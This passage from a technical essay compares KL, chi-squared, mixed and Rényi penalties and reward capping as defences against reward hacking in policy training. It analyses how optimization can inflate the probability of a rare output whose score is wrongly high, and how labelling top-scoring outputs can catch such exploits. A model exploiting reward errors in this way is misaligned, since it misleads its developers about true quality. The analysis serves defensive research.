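With $s=0.5$, $D=0.5$ and $r=10\%$, the break-even chance rises from 17% to 23%. With $D=5$ it would be 98%, but $q$ can't exceed 90% when $r$ is 10%, so tilting always has the higher expected gain. $D$ has no upper limit in principle, because a KL constraint doesn't bound the average of a heavy-tailed value. A small chance of enormous real value can therefore determine the result, so an estimate of $r$ is more useful than a precise estimate of $q$. For tasks graded right or wrong, $r$ is zero, while for a trading agent it may be close to one.

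Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. A rule's regret in a given case is how far it falls short of the better of the two rules, and the minimax-regret choice is the rule whose largest regret is smallest. Tilting's largest regret is $s$, and linear reweighting's is the larger of 0.1 and $D$. If heavy-tailed value is ruled out, the choice is linear reweighting whenever $s$ exceeds 0.1, even if the chance of heavy-tailed error is only 1%. At that chance and $s=0.5$, tilting has an expected gain of 0.99 and linear reweighting 0.896. If heavy-tailed value is possible and $D$ exceeds $s$, the choice is tilting.

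A designer could also sample each response from the linear policy with probability 5/6 and from the tilted policy otherwise. With $s=0.5$ and no heavy-tailed value, the regret is 0.083 whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed, which is lower than the worst-case regret of either policy alone. The mixture's KL divergence is at most the weighted average of the two policies' KL divergences.

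### Compromises as guesses about extra score

Mixing two trained policies is a crude compromise, and a single penalty can do better. The regularizers below all set the weight $w$ as a function of the score $U$. A KL penalty with coefficient $\kappa$ gives the same policy if the reward is $\kappa\log w(U)$, so each regularizer amounts to a guess about how much an extra point of score is worth:

| Regularizer | Equivalent reward under a KL penalty |
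|---|---|
| KL | Proportional to the score |
| Chi-squared | Logarithm of the score above a threshold |
| KL plus chi-squared | Proportional to the score at first, logarithmic at high scores |
| Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ | A multiple of the same logarithm; a smaller order gives a larger multiple |
| Divergence matched to a tail with parameter $\theta$ | Roughly the score to the power $\theta$ |
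| KL with a capped score | Proportional to the score up to the cap, then constant |

The scores alone can't show which guess is right.

### Mixing KL and chi-squared

Huang and colleagues allow the KL part of their penalty to have its own weight $\gamma$. The penalty is $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence plus $\gamma\beta$ times the KL divergence, and the optimal weights satisfy

$$w+\gamma\log w=\frac{U-\lambda}{\beta},$$

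where $\lambda$ makes them average 1. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dw}{dU}=\frac1\beta\cdot\frac{w}{w+\gamma}.$$

When $w$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, the slope is about $w/(\gamma\beta)$, so the weight grows exponentially, as it does under a KL penalty with coefficient $\gamma\beta$. When $w$ is much larger than $\gamma$, the slope is about $1/\beta$ and the weight grows linearly. The change happens around $w=\gamma$, where the slope is half its limiting value.

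For $\gamma=1$, Huang and colleagues bound the weight $w$ above and below. If $z$ is the right-hand side of the equation for the weights, then $w$ lies between $z/2$ and $z$ for $z\ge1$, and between $e^{z-e}$ and $e^z$ for $z\le1$. Since the average weight is 1, the exponential part covers only outputs that become less likely, while outputs that become much more likely get weights that are nearly linear in $z$.

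Their guarantee holds for $0 < \gamma \le 1$. Zero is excluded because the method needs some KL penalty. Within this range, $\gamma$ has little effect on the guarantee, since with the best $\beta$ the leading constant is $64+4\gamma$, which varies by about 6%.

One step of the proof uses the bound that the KL divergence is at most half the chi-squared divergence, but this isn't always true. For example, a policy that drops a tenth of the reference outputs has a KL divergence of 0.105, while half its chi-squared divergence is 0.056. Using the full chi-squared divergence gives a valid bound and changes only a constant.

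Huang and colleagues caution that the theorem may not capture the practical effect of $\gamma$. Changing $\gamma$ can alter both the range of the implied scores and whether the model class contains the optimal policy. In their summarization experiments they used $\gamma=1$ for some settings and 0.1 for others, but never changed it alone, so those runs don't isolate its effect. The mixed penalty of Wu and colleagues is the case $\gamma=\tfrac12$ with twice the coefficient.

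Following tilting further into the upper range requires $\gamma$ above 1, beyond the stated theorem. For a separately fitted reward model, though, the earlier argument for chi-squared regularization still works at any $\gamma\ge0$. With mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ under the reference policy and a comparator whose divergences are $\chi_*^2$ and $D_*$ (its KL divergence), the shortfall in true value is at most

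$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi_*^2}+\beta\Big(\frac{\chi_*^2}{2}+\gamma D_*\Big)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The proof only has to drop the policy's own KL term, which is never negative. For a comparator that always gives the same answer, one with reference probability one in a thousand, the bound with the best $\beta$ for each mixture is $63\varepsilon$ for pure chi-squared, $65\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=10$ and $80\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=100$.

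In numerical integration on Gaussian scores at 0.87 nats, the mixture with $\gamma=1$ has 5% less true gain than tilting. With $\gamma=10$, it has about 1% less at 0.92 nats. Setting $\gamma=10$ therefore removes most of the light-tailed loss and barely weakens this guarantee, but it makes extreme outputs several times more likely than linear reweighting does.

### Rényi orders

Rényi divergences offer another range of compromises. Zhang and colleagues show that, under a tight enough limit on the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$, the optimal weights are proportional to

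$$\max(U-\tau,\,0)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

At order 2 the weights are linear. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the power grows, the threshold moves far below the scores, and the weights approach an exponential, because $(1+(\alpha-1)U/\kappa)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ tends to $e^{U/\kappa}$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the power goes to zero and every output above the threshold gets the same weight.

Hölder's inequality extends the transfer bound to any order above 1:

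$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|X|\le e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha/\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}|X|^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\Big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha},$$

where $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence. The bound needs the error to have a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. Zhang and colleagues assume the same moment of the score for their optimal weights. A low order therefore demands a lighter tail, while a high order gives up more gain if the tail was light all along. For a cut-off at the average score, the Gaussian case has a closed form:

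| Order $\alpha$ | Power of $U-\tau$ | KL (nats) | Loss against tilting at equal KL, Gaussian scores | Pareto exponent must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 5.36 | 1% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.42 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 10% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 28% | 1.11 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.69 | 32% | 1 |

The rows differ in KL divergence, so part of the change in the loss comes from the strength of optimization. But linear reweighting loses about 10% at every KL divergence between 0.4 and 1 nat, so most of the difference between orders 2 and 10 comes from the order itself.

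Orders above 2 make sense only if the designer expects reward error with infinite variance. They also don't help the policy distinguish reward error from true reward. An infinite order amounts to selection above a threshold, which can fail under heavy-tailed error, as shown earlier. The training runs by Zhang and colleagues don't show how orders from 2 to 10 compare, because every run used the same coefficient.

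### Penalties matched to a known tail

Sometimes a designer may know roughly how fast the tail falls, for example that $P(U>x)$ behaves like $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$ with $\theta<1$. Such tails are heavier than exponential but lighter than any Pareto tail. Zhang and colleagues introduce a divergence for this situation, the reference average of

$$f_\theta(w)=w\,\log^{1/\theta}(w+A),$$

where $A\ge1$ is a constant that keeps the logarithm well behaved near zero. With $\theta=1$ and without $A$, it is the KL divergence. They use it only in proofs, and their experiments use Rényi penalties.

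Used as a penalty, it would give weights between the exponential and the linear. For large $w$ the derivative of $f_\theta$ is roughly $(1+\log w)^{1/\theta}$, so setting it equal to $(U-\lambda)/\beta$ yields

$$w\approx\exp\!\left[\Big(\frac{U-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)^{\theta}-1\right].$$

For $\theta=\tfrac12$, the weight grows like the exponential of a square root. If $A$ is small, an output that becomes a thousand times more likely adds about 48 to the divergence per unit of its new probability, compared with 6.9 for KL and 1,000 for chi-squared. Under the assumed tail, the weights have a finite average whenever $\beta$ exceeds $K$. The same kind of condition applies to a KL penalty when the tail is exponential.

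The approach fails if the true $\theta$ is smaller than the guess used in the penalty, because the average weight is then infinite at every $\beta$. No positive $\theta$ works for a Pareto tail, because $e^{x^\theta}$ eventually outgrows every power of $x$. A chi-squared penalty needs only a finite variance.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the gain in score, stated in terms of the Rényi divergence:

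$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U]\le C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,[D_\alpha+C_{\alpha,\theta}]^{1/\theta}+2\Big).$$

Here $C$ measures the scale of the centred score, and $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends on the order, $\theta$ and $A$. For a fixed order and tail, the ceiling grows only as a power of the divergence. At order 2, where $D_2=\log(1+\chi^2)$, it becomes far lower than the variance-only ceiling $\sigma_U\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as $\chi^2$ grows.

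The constants are large, however. For $\theta=\tfrac12$ and order 2, the formula allows a gain of at least $8.9\,C$ even if the policy hasn't changed. For scores with $P(U>x)=e^{-\sqrt x}$, where $C$ is about 4.9 and $\sigma_U$ about 4.5, the formula is tighter than the variance ceiling only once the chi-squared divergence exceeds roughly a million. Like the variance ceiling, it limits both deserved and undeserved gains.

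### Capping the score

The designer can cap the reward by replacing every score above some level with that level, then train with the usual KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

The cap has to apply to each output's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues describe the tempting mistake of maximizing a bounded function of the average score, such as a sigmoid, with a KL penalty. If the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can bring that function near its maximum with almost no KL divergence. Further optimization then only reduces the KL divergence towards zero. If the true value is light-tailed, the gain in true value also falls towards zero.

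The example with one output in a million scoring 20, and accurate Gaussian scores otherwise, allows a direct comparison. Every rule uses 0.68 nats:

| Rule | True gain if the 20 is deserved | True gain if that output is only average | Times likelier the rare output becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 1.61 | 0.53 | 54,000 |
| Tilting, scores capped at 5 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 175 |
| Mixed penalty, $\gamma=10$ | 1.16 | 1.16 | 230 |
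| Mixed penalty, $\gamma=1$ | 1.12 | 1.12 | 60 |
| Rényi order 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 220 |
| Linear reweighting | 1.05 | 1.05 | 33 |

All four compromises do better than linear reweighting whether or not the score is accurate. Linear reweighting is more conservative than this example requires, because a one-in-a-million output is still negligible when it becomes 200 times as likely.

The last column shows when the extra caution would help. If the exploit had a reference probability of one in a thousand and the coefficients stayed the same, capped tilting would give it about 15% of the probability and linear reweighting about 3%. The cap at 5 also works well here because the ordinary scores almost never exceed 5. In practice, the designer has to know how high accurate scores go, and a cap set too high does not solve the problem.

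A cap loses the most true reward when extreme scores are accurate. In the example, the true gain is 27% lower with the cap than with uncapped tilting. If the rare output were worth 100 and scored accordingly, the gain with the cap would rise only from 1.17 to 1.19, because capped training treats that output the same as one worth 5. Training with the mixed or Rényi penalty still favors higher scores, so it can find such outputs if the penalty is weakened.

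Smoother transformations are a compromise. A designer who already has a KL training pipeline can try any weighting rule in this section by training on the rule's equivalent reward, with thresholds set separately for each prompt.

### Checking the highest scores

Labels from people or another trusted source can replace part of the guess. In the example, if outputs that wrongly score 20 are average in true quality, uncapped tilting beats capped tilting only when more than about 60% of the scores of 20 are correct. If those outputs are instead as far below average as a correct 20 is above it, the threshold rises to 80%. A hundred labels on outputs that score 20 give an estimate of this percentage with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is often enough to choose between the two methods.

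Training makes those outputs easier to find because it makes them more likely. Once a policy gives an exploit 5.4% of its probability, as tilting does here, a random sample of 100 answers misses it only 0.4% of the time. Inspecting the highest-scoring answers at regular intervals would then catch the problem before the end of the run. An exploit that the policy produces once in 100,000 answers is harder to find, because seeing it at least once with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 samples, though only the highest-scoring few need labels.

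With enough labels, the designer can estimate $h(u)$, the average true value at score $u$, and tilt on that estimate instead of the raw score. Tilting on the exact $h(U)$ would give the highest true value per nat of KL divergence, so a good estimate removes the need to choose a shape for the weights. The estimate is least reliable at the highest scores, where there are the fewest labelled outputs. Adding a chi-squared or mixed penalty would limit the damage from errors there.

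### Choosing the settings from data

A designer who settles on chi-squared regularization still has to choose $\beta$. The value that gives the best guarantee in Huang and colleagues' analysis depends on how well the reference policy covers the comparator, which nobody knows in advance. They propose a default that uses only the size of the dataset and the range of the scores, but its guarantee has a worse rate. In the simplified bound from earlier, the default corresponds to $\beta=\varepsilon$. For a comparator with a chi-squared divergence of 1, this is the best choice, and the bound is $2\varepsilon$. For a comparator that always gives an answer the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, the default gives a bound of $532\varepsilon$, more than eight times the $63\varepsilon$ from the best $\beta$.

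Huang and colleagues also prove that one coefficient achieves the better rate for all comparators at once, if a class of bounded reward models contains the true reward. They leave open how to find this coefficient from data, because it depends on the coverage and true reward of every policy under consideration.

When the error tail is unknown, a natural approach is to label a held-out sample of reference answers and compare weighted averages of their true value under different settings. This works for the ordinary part of the distribution, but 10,000 labelled answers would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million output. Without that output, the scores look perfectly accurate and Gaussian, so uncapped tilting comes out best in the comparison, even though it does worst if the missing output is an exploit. Validation therefore has to include outputs from the trained policies.

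Zhang and colleagues likewise leave the choice of the Rényi order unsolved and call estimating it an important next step. They point to a related method from Ferrari and Yang (2010), who studied a family of estimators with a similar order parameter and picked the order that minimizes an estimate of the asymptotic mean squared error. Applying this idea to reward training would require estimating the true gain at each order. That can't be done from scores alone, so any such method would need labels too.

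### What robust statistics suggests

Statisticians have long faced a version of this trade-off. The sample mean is the most efficient estimate of the centre of Gaussian data, but a few extreme values can make it badly wrong. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared protection against such values to insurance, with the efficiency lost on clean data as the premium. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, found the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance when a fixed share of the data comes from an unknown symmetric distribution. It treats small deviations as the mean does and clips large ones, much as a cap clips high scores.

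Huber's estimator with the usual clipping point of 1.345 standard deviations is 95% efficient on Gaussian data, meaning that the sample mean would reach the same precision with 95% as much data. The median is more resistant to outliers but is 64% efficient.

The 10% loss from linear reweighting isn't directly comparable to the loss from Huber's estimator, because it measures gain rather than resource use. With the cut-off at the average score, linear reweighting needs 0.98 nats for a gain that tilting achieves with 0.79, so it is about 80% efficient in its use of KL divergence. This efficiency loss is four times that of Huber's estimator. The mixture with $\gamma=1$ is about 90% efficient at 0.87 nats, and the one with $\gamma=10$ is about 98% efficient at 0.92.

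The analogy fails partly because a robust estimator deals with a fixed share of bad data, while policy training can increase that share by searching for high scores. If one value in a million is wrong by 20 standard deviations, even the ordinary mean moves by only 0.00002 standard deviations on average. Tilting raised the same share of bad outputs to 5.4% of the probability. A reward model can therefore need protection even when its errors are too rare to noticeably affect an estimate of the mean.

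Ignoring outliers can also lose more in reward training than in estimating the centre of a distribution. An extreme value carries little information about the centre of a symmetric distribution, so an estimator loses little by discounting it. In reward training, an extreme score may belong to the best available answer, and ignoring it then loses the value of that answer. Efficiency on Gaussian data doesn't measure this loss.
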